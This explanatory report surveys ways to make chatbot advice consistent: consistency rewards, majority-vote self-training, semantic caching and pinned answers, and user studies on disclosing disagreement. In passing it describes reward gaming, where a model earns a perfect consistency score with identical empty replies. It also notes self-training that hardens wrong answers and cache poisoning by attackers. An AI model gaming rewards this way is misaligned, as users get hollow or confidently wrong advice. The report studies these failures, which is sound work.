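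The reward has two parts, both based on Shannon entropy, which is higher when a text spreads its use more evenly over many symbols:

$$H(r) = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

where *p*(*v*) is the share of symbol *v* in the answer *r*. The "helpfulness" reward is the answer's entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The consistency reward is highest when the answers to the two versions have the same entropy, and falls as the gap between them grows. The total is a weighted average of the two. Without the helpfulness part, the model could earn a perfect consistency score by giving everyone the same short, empty reply.

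Prabhune and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small open model, for up to 250 steps. Their dataset has 870 gendered questions, based on more than 400 real ones from sites such as Reddit and Quora. The table shows the average entropy of the answers to test questions.

| Questions | Before: male, female | Gap | After: male, female | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 4.56, 4.62 | 0.06 | 4.56, 4.56 | 0.00 |
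| Investments | 4.35, 4.56 | 0.21 | 4.45, 4.48 | 0.03 |

The gaps shrank, and helpfulness, as measured by entropy, hardly changed. But neither gap was statistically significant before training (*p* = 0.07 and 0.16), although the paper describes the original differences as significant. The difference was significant at the 5% level on 3 of the 51 individual questions before training and on 2 afterward, about as many as chance would produce. The average gap per question fell from 0.027 to 0.015 for jobs and from 0.036 to 0.030 for investments. Training may therefore have narrowed a difference that was already small.

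Entropy is also a poor measure of whether two answers give the same advice. The answers "repay the loan, don't keep the savings" and "keep the savings, don't repay the loan" use the same words, so they have the same entropy and would earn a perfect consistency score. Prabhune and colleagues acknowledge that entropy may miss some of what users mean by consistency. In one example they report, the trained model's college recommendations became similar for the boy and the girl. But their main comparison uses averages, which can match even if two answers to the same prompt recommend different things.

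*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) compares the answers more directly. Its method rewards each answer for sharing words and short phrases with the answers to other paraphrases of the same question. The two sentences about the loan would still score highly. Developers can add a reward for accuracy when the correct answer is known, but the method works without one.

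*Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) rewards both accuracy and consistency in models that answer questions about images. Answers that are both wrong and inconsistent get the lowest reward, so a model that can't find the right answer can still get a higher reward by giving the same wrong one each time.

All these methods require someone to decide which questions are equivalent. A student's gender shouldn't change which college a model recommends, but medical advice should take into account whether the patient is pregnant. If a developer treated two prompts as equivalent when they differed in a relevant way, training would teach the model to ignore that difference.

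### Training on the majority answer

A developer can also train a model to prefer the answer it gives most often, which requires no answer key. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, had a model answer each mathematics problem eight times. They then trained it to prefer a response with the most common final answer over one with the least common. Clearer majorities counted for more, with a 7–1 split given a weight of 0.75. They dropped problems on which fewer than half of the responses agreed.

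After two rounds of training, the accuracy of Llama-3 8B with greedy decoding rose from 41.2% to 63.9% on school mathematics and from 14.5% to 19.7% on competition problems. On the school problems, a single answer from the trained model was more accurate than an eight-sample vote by the original model (51.8%). A similar method that used the correct answers did only slightly better, at 64.3%.

The share of responses that gave the most common answer also rose with each round. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the models' answers had become more accurate and less varied, and that training had taught the models to give in a single response the answer that a vote would have chosen. Voting still helped the trained model, but its advantage over greedy decoding on the school problems fell from 10.6 to 7.2 percentage points.

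In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the test questions without showing them the correct answers. They sampled 64 responses per question and treated the majority answer as correct. A response earned a reward of 1 if it matched that answer and 0 if it didn't. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
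| AMC (competition mathematics) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |

The other five models in the main comparison improved on GPQA, but only by 1 to 5 points. In some tests, a trained model also became more accurate than the original model's majority vote. Zuo and colleagues explain that the model takes new votes as it improves, so the answers it trains on get better too.

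For advice about a loan or a lease, the developer would first have to group the answers by what they recommend, as in a vote over free text. Training would then build any mistakes in that grouping into the model.

### How close training gets to certainty

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a formula for how much a round of majority training can change the model. If the majority answer starts with probability *p*, the most that its probability can rise to is

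$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. In other words, a full round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a fixed factor. The table applies this to the loan question, where 70% of answers recommend repaying, with β set to 1 so that the odds grow by a factor of 2.72 each time.

| Full rounds | Answers recommending "repay" | Chance that two users get opposite advice |
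|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 42% |
| 1 | 86.4% | 23.5% |
| 2 | 94.5% | 10.4% |
| 3 | 97.9% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 0.6% |

Actual training moves only part of the way in each round. The probability gets closer to 100% with each round but never reaches it, because multiplying finite odds by a finite factor always gives finite odds. If a million people asked the loan question after five full rounds, the model would still tell about 2,900 of them to keep their savings.

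Greedy decoding could remove that remaining random variation, and training would make greedy decoding less vulnerable to rounding differences. If a single token decided the answer, training would widen the gap between the two scores from 0.85 to 5.8. In the caching tests described earlier, no token with a gap above 3 flipped. But the formula covers only questions used in training. The effect on other questions depends on how the training happens to generalize.

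### When the majority is wrong

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of wrong majority answers. The first is that a limited sample may happen to favor an answer the model gives less often. For example, if 45% of a model's answers recommend repaying, "repay" will still win about 18% of 64-sample votes, and training could then begin to make the minority view the standard advice. Taking more samples makes this less likely. The second is that the model's most common answer is wrong, which more samples can't correct in training or in a vote.

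He and colleagues trained a small Qwen model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding confident answers instead of using a vote. In 22 cases, training strengthened the model's original answer, whether right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

They also trained the model with majority votes on about 17,000 problems. At first its accuracy improved about as much as it did when they trained it with the correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while its answers kept growing more consistent. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports a similar rise and fall. It also finds that leaving out the wrong majority answers stabilizes training, so those answers were probably the main cause of the fall.

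Wrong majority answers don't always do this much damage. Wilson and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that when a model trains on many questions at once, less than 1% of the change in its answer to a question comes from that question's own label. If the wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel out. Across five models, the updates from majority answers matched those from correct answers within measurement error, but the models trained on correct answers still performed better in the end.

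The most harmful errors may be those that a model makes on many questions. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), a change that moves all answers the same way, such as toward a preferred value or format, is rewarded on every question at once. For example, a model that recommends caution on most questions might learn to recommend it on all of them, including those where it had previously recommended acting.

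Small training sets seem safer. In tests by He and colleagues, training caused a collapse with 512 or more problems but not with 128 or fewer. In one experiment, they trained a model on 32 problems for which almost all of its majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, all of its majority answers to these problems were wrong, and it gave them more consistently. Its scores on two other tests still improved, so a company that looked only at those scores would miss this change.

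### What happens to the spread

Before this kind of training, the spread of repeated answers is some indication of how close a decision was. Suppose the model favors one recommendation by 55 to 45 on one question and by 99 to 1 on another. Twenty samples will almost never be unanimous on the first question, but will be unanimous 82% of the time on the second. After five full rounds of the calculation above, they will be unanimous 90% of the time on the first and 99.9% on the second, so someone who asked each question 20 times would usually see no difference between them.

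As Prasad and colleagues trained their models, the models increasingly gave the same answer all eight times they were asked a question, which left no rarer answer to train against. The researchers had to draw eight more samples at a higher temperature to find disagreement.

*JURY-RL* (2026) shows that GRPO penalizes minority answers more heavily as they become rarer. With a reward of 1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other, a 14–6 split gives each majority answer an advantage of 0.65 and each minority answer −1.53. If 31 of 32 answers agree, the advantages are 0.18 and −5.57. In training on lease questions, the only answer that mentions a bad break clause could therefore get the largest penalty. The method also penalizes good answers that differ from the majority when a question has several, which is why *MS-TTRL* (2026) tries to preserve a variety of outcomes.

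Calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, can also get worse. In the collapse that He and colleagues describe, agreement rose while accuracy fell, which made agreement a misleading sign of correctness. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model learned to base its stated confidence on agreement among ten samples. Agreement itself had a calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, of 0.093. After training on agreement, the model's stated confidence had an error of 0.432, worse than before training. Training on the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true reduced the error to 0.050. The experiment trained the model's confidence, not its answers, but it shows that training can greatly magnify a modest bias in agreement.

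Adjusting a model's temperature after training can correct some overconfidence. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) studied models trained repeatedly on their own output, without a vote. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, standard self-training left a calibration error of 0.090, and adjusting the temperature without using correct answers didn't reduce it. When half of the training data came from a reference set, the error was 0.192, and the same adjustment reduced it to 0.074. But changing the temperature never reorders the next-token scores, so a provider can't use it to detect that training has strengthened the wrong recommendation.

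## What happens when an answer is stored and given again?

Training can make a model more likely to give a particular recommendation but can't guarantee it, and most companies that use a commercial model can't retrain it. They can instead save one of its answers and send the same text to the next person who asks the same question. This copies the professional's habit of keeping a record, and it works with any model because the model doesn't have to run the second time.

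### Stored answers and stored computation

Providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer "prompt caching", which stores the server's computation for the start of a request, not the reply. This is the prefix caching that can slightly change a model's arithmetic. It makes requests cheaper and faster, but the model still generates every token of the reply, so a user who asks about her loan twice can still get opposite advice.

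*SemanticALLI* (2026) makes the same distinction between reusing a model's internal states and storing its inputs and outputs. The names for these methods are easy to confuse, because Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025) use "prompt caching" in *vCache* to mean storing complete answers.

### Exact matches

The simplest store returns an old answer only if the new question is identical to an old one. The software uses a hash function to turn each question into a short code, which is always the same for the same text, and files the answer under that code. A lookup takes almost no time, however many answers the store holds. The user gets the stored text word for word, regardless of the temperature setting, server traffic or current model version. If two people ask the same new question at the same moment, they can still get different answers, because neither answer has been stored yet. The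 software can prevent this by making one of them wait for the other's answer.

Exact matches are rare, though. In *InstCache*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2024) counted repeated opening prompts in WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT, and found that only 3.7% were repeats after filtering. The filter removed greetings and test messages, but also identical prompts from the same internet address, so the figure leaves out most people who asked their own question again.

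Zou and colleagues get more matches by predicting questions. They train a small model on past prompts, use it to list the prompts it assigns the highest probability, and generate an answer to each before anyone asks. With 18.7 million stored prompts, this method matched 8.2% of new prompts in WildChat. An expert could in principle review such answers before any user sees them, but 18.7 million are too many to review in full.

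### Matching by meaning

A semantic cache also reuses an answer when the new question has different wording. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. An embedding model turns the new question into a list of numbers.
2. The software finds the stored question whose list is most similar.
3. It compares this similarity with a threshold, such as 0.8.
4. If the similarity reaches the threshold, the user gets the stored answer. Otherwise the model writes a new answer, and the software stores it with its question.

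The similarity is usually the cosine of the angle between the two lists *a* and *b*, treated as arrows in a space with many dimensions:

$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as they diverge.

Suppose the store contains the question "Can I take paracetamol with warfarin?" and the answer "Yes, an occasional normal dose is usually fine." Warfarin prevents blood clots, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. Two new questions arrive, and their similarities to the stored question are made up for this example.

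| New question | Similarity | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is paracetamol safe if I'm on warfarin?" | 0.93 | Stored answer (right) | New answer | New answer |
| "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" | 0.96 | Stored answer (false hit) | Stored answer (false hit) | New answer (right) |

At a threshold of 0.90, the person who asks about ibuprofen gets dangerous advice. At 0.98 she doesn't, but the paraphrase no longer matches the stored question either, so two people who ask about paracetamol in different words may get different advice. No threshold works for both questions, because the one that needs a different answer is more similar to the stored question than the one that needs the same answer. Zou and colleagues found a real example of such a false match, in which a question about Alan Turing's views on consciousness matched a stored question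 about Hugh Everett's.

*A Generative Caching System for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends higher thresholds for requests for computer code than for ordinary text. The warfarin questions are ordinary text, so that rule wouldn't protect the patient. A developer could require both questions to name the same drugs, but each subject has its own details that change the answer.

### How often the wrong answer comes back

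Early semantic caches produced many false hits, in which a new question received the stored answer to a different one. In *MeanCache*, Gill, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) compared their cache with GPTCache, a widely used open-source one. They loaded 1,000 questions into each and then sent 1,000 more, of which 300 repeated a stored question and 700 were new. GPTCache returned a stored answer to 233 of the 700 new questions and MeanCache to 89. Only 52% of GPTCache's reused answers went to a matching question, compared with 72% of MeanCache's, though MeanCache missed slightly more of the real repeats. MeanCache had fewer false hits because its embedding model was trained on pairs of matching questions and its similarity threshold was higher, 0.83 instead of 0.7.

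Raising the threshold doesn't always make a match more trustworthy. Zou and colleagues ran GPTCache on English prompts from WildChat and had another model, DeepSeek V3, judge whether each matched pair would have similar answers. At a threshold of 0.90, the cache answered 22.0% of prompts and the judge rejected 29.9% of the matches. At 0.95, it answered 17.7% and the judge rejected 33.6%. The stricter threshold removed more good matches than bad ones. But some of the verdicts are debatable, such as the rejection of a match between two requests for help creating a blog.

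A single threshold also treats all stored questions alike. In 45,000 classification prompts, Schroeder and colleagues found that the similarity scores of right and wrong matches overlapped heavily, and the best threshold varied widely from one stored question to another.

### Setting a limit on errors

Schroeder and colleagues' system, vCache, therefore learns a separate rule for each stored question. The operator sets the largest acceptable share of errors, δ, for example 1%. Whenever the model writes a new answer, the software checks whether the nearest stored answer would have matched it, and records the result along with the similarity. From these records it estimates the probability *p* that the stored answer is correct for a new question at a given similarity. It then reuses the stored answer with probability

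$$\frac{\delta}{1-p}$$

or always, if this is more than 1. Otherwise the model writes a new answer. If *p* is 95% and the limit is 1%, the software reuses the stored answer 20% of the time. Since 5% of those reused answers are wrong, errors make up 1% of all replies. To allow for short records, the software uses a cautious estimate of *p*.

Schroeder and colleagues report that vCache reuses up to 12.5 times as many answers as methods with fixed thresholds or specially trained embeddings, with error rates up to 26 times lower. *MVR-cache* (2026) divides each question into segments before comparing it, and reuses more answers than vCache under the same error limit.

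This kind of limit can work against stable advice, because a stored answer counts as "correct" only if it matches a new one from the model. Suppose the software compares recommendations and has stored "repay the loan", which 70% of new answers recommend. The stored answer then counts as wrong 30% of the time, even when a user asks exactly the same question. With a 1% limit, the user would get the stored answer only about once in 30 requests, and otherwise a new answer, which might differ. In the published algorithm, a new answer that differs from the stored one is also stored, so the store could hold both recommendations for one question. A mistake that the model makes every time also counts as correct, because the stored and new answers match.

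vCache also reuses fewer answers than its limit allows. Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, tested it on three public collections of prompts, where it made only 12% to 55% of the permitted errors. It can't reuse an answer until it has at least four comparisons for that entry, and many entries never got that many. Fixed thresholds could err in the other direction, with up to 10.3 times the permitted errors.

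Cui and colleagues' own system, Surplus, pools the records of questions that are paraphrases of one another. It reuses the safest matches first and stops when its estimate of total errors approaches the limit. To keep this estimate accurate, it takes a random fifth of the questions it could have answered from the store and sends them to the model instead. Each wrong stored answer it finds this way suggests that about four others reached users. Surplus stayed within the limit in all 15 combinations of collection and limit, and vCache did so in 14.

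With a 1% limit on errors, Surplus used stored answers for 25.5% of chatbot prompts and 6.9% of web searches, compared with 16.4% and 3.5% for vCache. The chatbot collection included paraphrases written by a model, so real prompts would probably match stored ones less often. The strictness of the limit also depends on the labels that define an error, and for web searches human reviewers applied a stricter standard than the benchmark's labels.

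Surplus saves computation but doesn't keep advice the same. More than nine in ten of the web searches still got a newly generated answer, and because of the random checks, even someone who repeats a question word for word has at least a one-in-five chance of getting one.

When users share a store of answers, an attacker who gets a false answer into it can have that answer sent to other people. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) tries to prevent this attack.

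### Choosing the answer to pin

The operator of a cache loses little if an entry disappears. When the cache is full, the software typically deletes the entries that have gone unused the longest, and the next person to ask one of those questions gets a newly generated answer, which may be different. Pinning means recording one answer as the standard answer to a question and giving it again until somebody deliberately revises it. It can use the same storage as a cache, but somebody has to choose the answer and decide who will get it and when it should change.

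If the service pins the first answer the model generates, everyone who asks later gets the result of one random draw. On the loan question, there is a 30% chance that the pinned advice will be to keep the savings. Pinning the winner of a 21-sample vote reduces that chance to less than 3%. The company takes the vote only once, so it can afford a large one. A 55-to-45 question needed about 380 samples for two votes to agree 95% of the time. If 10,000 people ask that question, those samples cost less than 4% as much as generating an answer for each person.

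The stored answer can also come from a stronger model. In *MemBoost*, Köster, Liu and colleagues (2026) store a larger model's answers with a timestamp and let a small model reuse them. They tested this with 5,000 requests drawn from 768 business exam questions, some repeated far more often than others. In one test, the small model got 43.5% right by itself and 81.8% with the store, slightly more than the larger model's 79.9%. But the small model writes the final reply from the entries it receives, so it may change the stored recommendation.

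For the most common questions, a professional could review each answer before the service pins it. This would cover only a small part of what people ask. In the filtered WildChat data, the most frequent prompt appeared 3,551 times and the second most frequent only 155 times. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) uses a model as the reviewer, but only to check whether a stored answer fits a new question. The model runs in the background because an extra model call before each reply would make users wait. The paper's main results assume that this model never makes a mistake.

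### Who gets it, and for which facts

A stored answer can be reused within one conversation, for one user or for everyone. Within a conversation, the text the model reads already includes the earlier answer. A record kept for one user can give her the same advice next month, but her partner might still get the opposite. Only a record shared across users removes the 42% chance that a couple who ask about their loan separately will get conflicting advice, but if the stored answer is wrong, everyone gets the same mistake.

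Gill and colleagues designed MeanCache to keep a separate record for each user, stored on the user's own device for privacy. They examined the questions of 20 regular ChatGPT users and found that, on average, 31% of a person's questions closely resembled one that person had asked before, so such a record could be used often. If a user receives a stored answer and then asks the model for a new one, MeanCache counts the stored answer as a false hit and adjusts its threshold. A user who only wanted a second opinion would therefore probably make later reuse less likely, even though the stored answer fit her question.

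The service also has to decide which personal facts to store as part of the question. Someone with a year's savings and someone with none may need different advice about repaying a loan, but if the service stores only the words "Should I repay the loan early?", one of them can get the other's answer. If it also stores every detail that users mention, hardly any two questions will match. Six relevant facts with four possible values each make 4⁶ = 4,096 versions of the loan question.

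One solution is to store a rule instead of an answer, such as "Repay the loan if it charges more interest than your savings earn and you would still have six months' expenses left." The software can then ask for the facts and apply the rule. Two people with the same facts get the same advice, and a woman who loses her job can get different advice without any change to the stored rule. Somebody still has to choose a sensible rule, and the rule may leave out a fact that matters.

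Some relevant facts appear only in earlier messages. For example, the answer to "Can I take it with alcohol?" depends on which drug the user named. When looking for a stored answer, MeanCache compares the conversation so far as well as the latest question. In a test with 450 queries written by GPT-4, 98% of the answers MeanCache reused went to a matching question, compared with 66% for GPTCache.

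### When a pinned answer should change

A pinned answer needs revision when new evidence appears, a guideline changes or somebody finds a mistake. In *Many Steps into One*, Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) studied stored answers and other stored shortcuts whose underlying facts change. Such shortcuts save work at first, but after the change they keep producing wrong answers without warning.

Many systems try to detect stored answers that have become unreliable by counting votes. They raise an answer's score by one when it works, lower it by one when it fails, and delete the answer if the score falls too low. Suppose a stored answer about tax is right for 95% of the people who receive it, and a new law reduces this to 75%. Successes still outnumber failures three to one, so the score keeps rising. Zhou and colleagues calculate that the vote counters in two published systems would have at least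 a 50% and an 89% chance, respectively, of never deleting this answer.

They recommend weighting each outcome by how strongly it points to a change. A failure is five times as likely after the new law as before (25% against 5%), while a success is only 0.79 times as likely (75% against 95%). The software keeps a suspicion score *S*, which never falls below zero, and adds the logarithm of the relevant ratio after each checked answer:

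$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + \ell_n), \qquad \ell_n = \begin{cases} \ln(0.25/0.05) \approx 1.61 & \text{after a failure} \\ \ln(0.75/0.95) \approx -0.24 & \text{after a success} \end{cases}$$

One failure therefore counts about as much as seven successes. Before the law changes, the score falls by an average of 0.14 per outcome, so it stays near zero. Afterward, it rises by an average of 0.23 per outcome until it crosses a limit and the software withdraws the entry. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, a change in the facts cut a shortcut's reliability from 100% to 37%. The weighted score detected this at the fourth checked answer. The vote counters never detected it, and the shortcut gave 2,427 outdated answers under them, compared with 29 under the weighted score.

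The same formula shows why it is hard to store answers to rarely asked questions safely. It implies that about 21 checked answers are needed to distinguish a stored answer that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of trusting the worse one. If people ask the question once a month, collecting that many takes almost two years, and a yearly change in tax law would restart the count before it reached 21.

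All this requires checking whether individual answers were right. Zhou and colleagues used factual questions and programming tasks, which software could check. But it may not be clear for years, if ever, whether advice to repay a loan was right. Another part of their method is probably more useful for advice, which is to withdraw the affected pinned answers as soon as a notice arrives that a fact has changed. To do this, the service must record which law, price or medical guideline each pinned answer relies on.

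A new model is a weaker reason to revise a pinned answer. The pinned text no longer depends on the model that wrote it, so an upgrade leaves it unchanged. If a vote by the new model contradicts the pinned answer, the difference may come from better information or only from a different leaning. That is a reason to have someone review the pinned answer, but not to replace it automatically.

Correcting a stored answer does not help people who have already acted on it. A doctor who realized she had given a patient wrong advice about two drugs would normally try to reach him. A chatbot service could do the same only if it knew who had received each answer, which conflicts with the privacy that Gill and colleagues want to protect. A possible compromise is to send every device a list of corrections, which software on the device would compare with the user's own record. The published algorithms for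 vCache, MeanCache and Surplus include no step for telling earlier recipients that an answer has changed.

### Memory of past conversations

Several chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can draw on a user's past conversations in a new one. This gives each user a record of earlier advice, but a less exact one than a pinned answer. The software typically searches or summarizes the old conversations and adds some of that text to the new request, and the model writes a new answer. If the summary includes only the fact that the user asked about repaying a loan, the model won't receive the earlier recommendation.

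When the model is given its earlier recommendation, its new answer will probably agree with it, as later answers did in Shkolnikov's and Armstrong's experiments. Those experiments used short answers within one conversation, so advice from weeks earlier may have less effect.

This influence could make a model keep giving advice that it first gave by chance. Suppose it told a user in March to keep her savings, which only 30% of its answers recommend. In April, the model gets that advice in its input and may repeat it and argue for it. Even a convincing argument wouldn't show that the March advice was right.

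A service could reduce this risk by giving the model the user's debts, income and savings from memory but leaving out the old recommendation. It could then take a vote and compare the winner with the old recommendation. If they agree, the user gets the same advice as before, and the model has reached it without reading its earlier answer. If they disagree, somebody should review the old advice before the service repeats it.

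### Answering for a chatbot's words

A company may have to answer for what its chatbot tells customers, whether or not it kept a record. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had booked a flight after a grandmother's death in November 2022. Air Canada's website chatbot had suggested that customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterward, but employees later told Moffatt that the airline didn't allow this.

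Air Canada admitted that the chatbot's words were "misleading", as Out-Law News reports, but argued that the reply had linked to the correct information. It also claimed that the chatbot was a separate legal person, but this argument failed, according to the legal blog barnoldlaw (2024). The tribunal found that the airline owed a duty of care to the chatbot's users and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Thompson (2024) gives the damages for negligent misrepresentation as $650.88, roughly the difference between the two fares. Fox Business' *Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong info* puts the total, with interest and fees, at 812 Canadian dollars.

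Business Law Today explains that the tribunal didn't expect customers to check one part of a company's website against another. It also made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page. The law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* adds that the decision leaves unclear whether Air Canada's chatbot used artificial intelligence at all. If it didn't, Moffatt may have received a stored text that other customers also got, and repeating it gave the airline no defense.

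The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal, not a court, so it has limited weight elsewhere. Where the test is reasonable care, a company would probably be better off with a pinned answer that an expert had reviewed than with a randomly generated answer that nobody had read. But its records could count against it if they showed that it kept sending the pinned answer after its policy changed. Moffatt's claim concerned one wrong answer, so the case doesn't settle what a company owes two customers who ask the same question and get opposite advice.

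## What do users do when told that the sampled answers disagree?

A service can sample ten answers, find that three contradict the other seven, and still show the user one confident reply. Voting, training and stored answers all give the user a single reply like this, with no sign that the model might have advised the opposite. The service could add a disagreement notice, a statement that repeated samples gave different recommendations.

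Few users would discover the disagreement on their own. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who regularly use chatbots. The two least common ways of checking a reply were comparing answers from several chatbots and asking the chatbot how confident it was.

### Ways to disclose a disagreement

Suppose seven of ten answers recommend repaying a loan early and three recommend keeping the savings. The service could tell the user about this split in at least five ways.

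| Form | What the user sees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Several full answers | Two or more of the ten replies, side by side | How common each recommendation is, unless she sees all ten |
| Highlighted differences | The same replies, with matching or conflicting passages in color | Which differences matter for her decision |
| A count | "7 of 10 answers advise repaying the loan" | The reasons on either side |
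| A verbal notice | "Some answers to this question advise keeping the savings" | How many |
| A confidence label | "Low confidence" or "70% confident" | What the other answers recommended, and where the figure comes from |

Only the first two let the user read the arguments against the majority's advice. The other three depend on software to decide which answers agree, so grouping the answers differently would change the notice.

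Full answers avoid that step, but most of the differences between them don't matter. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) put 20 questions to ChatGPT and compared 60 pairs of its replies, some to reworded or follow-up questions. The most common difference was a paraphrase, though some pairs gave different main answers and others added or changed supporting details. Someone who reads several replies therefore has to find the real conflict among many harmless variations. Lee and colleagues suggest that software could highlight the differences and label each by type.

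### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Telling a user that the sampled answers about the loan disagree could lower her trust in the chatbot (her opinion of it) and her reliance on it (how far she follows its advice). If the question has a right answer, the notice could also make her final decision more or less accurate.

Trust, reliance and the quality of decisions don't always change together. In the interviews reported in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted teaching staff more than AI but relied more on AI, which was easier to reach and let them ask anonymously. A notice that the sampled answers disagree could also make people reject good and bad advice equally often, which would reduce reliance without necessarily improving their decisions.

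### Do people trust the chatbot less?

In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues asked 252 people in the US and UK which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Only about a fifth of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Each participant gave an answer and then read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. Conflict between the passages had a small but reliable effect, lowering participants' ratings of the AI's ability by 0.16 standard deviations (95% interval 0.09 to 0.23).

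Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, found that showing people several answers instead of one had no significant effect on questionnaire measures of trust, workload or how human the system seemed. They recruited 19 people at their university and gave each one question. Every participant saw a single GPT-4 answer, a set of ten answers, and another set of ten with similar passages highlighted in matching colors. With so few participants, the study could probably have detected only a large effect.

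In the interviews, people interpreted the same kind of display differently. One participant concluded from conflicting answers that the model "has no idea what it's talking about", while another took the variety of facts as a sign that it was knowledgeable. A participant who kept getting the same main answer to a question about Jupiter and Saturn "wouldn't even check Google". Showing repeated answers may therefore increase reliance whenever the samples agree, even on a mistake.

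Warren and colleagues tested confidence labels on a much larger group of 5,151 American chatbot users. Each person saw a screenshot of one question and one reply, about house plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some replies carried a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence about how far sources agreed. The researchers assigned high or low confidence regardless of whether the reply was right.

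On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence replies at 3.77 and low-confidence replies at 3.62. Right replies also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so a label unrelated to correctness influenced people's judgments as much as correctness did. Sentences expressing high or low confidence had no detectably different effect on perceived accuracy from the labels. One low-confidence sentence, "not all the sources I checked agree on this information", was close to a verbal disagreement notice.

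The eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage as the probability that the reply was right, and others as the share of the reply that was accurate or that matched its source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer. If a service reported seven matching answers out of ten as "70% confident", users could read that in any of these ways. With "7 of 10 answers", they would at least see what the software counted, but none of these experiments showed people such a count.

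Warren and colleagues measured trust and perceived accuracy but didn't ask anyone to make a decision. Their labels also didn't come from repeated sampling, so the results apply only indirectly to disagreement notices.

### Do people stop following the majority?

To measure reliance, Lee and colleagues counted how many participants whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to the AI's answer. When three passages split two to one, the researchers treated the majority answer as the AI's. The table combines the study's groups.

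| The AI's answer | One passage, or several that agreed | Three passages, split two to one |
|---|---|---|
| Right, when the participant had been wrong | 36 of 38 switched (95%) | 27 of 38 switched (71%) |
| Wrong, when the participant had been right | 18 of 19 switched (95%) | 11 of 16 switched (69%) |

Disagreement made people less likely to follow the AI, but by about the same amount whether the majority answer was right or wrong. It kept some people from accepting a wrong answer and others from accepting a correct one. The groups are small, especially the 16 people in the last cell, so a moderate difference between the rows could have gone unnoticed.

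A contradiction within a single answer may help people reject mistakes. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer objective questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of those. Those who noticed an inconsistency often asked further questions. One participant, comparing the debut of Tesla's first car with the founding of Dropbox, saw ChatGPT change a date from 2008 to 2006 and reached the right answer after three more rounds of questions.

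Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. They measured reliance by how often participants' answers agreed with Theta's, and also recorded accuracy and confidence. People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers had not assigned them at random, so something else about those three questions could have contributed to the effect.

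In Lee and colleagues' experiment, links to sources had a more selective effect than disagreement did, increasing agreement with Theta's right answers and reducing agreement with its wrong ones. This may be because a source can help readers find out which answer is right, while a disagreement notice only gives them a reason to check.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied how people react to doubt in everyday use, which experiments can't show. They used a model to classify what users wrote after a chatbot's reply in large collections of real conversations. In 28.7% of 368,644 suitable exchanges, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the reply. Users did both more often after replies that expressed uncertainty, and leaned slightly toward asking rather than disputing. This may be because the chatbots expressed uncertainty more often on questions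 that people would have checked anyway.

The records also don't show whether users looked elsewhere. Biswas and Lin counted asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" as a form of checking, but it is a poor way to find out whether the samples disagree, because the first answer is still in the conversation and influences the next one.

### Do people reach better answers?

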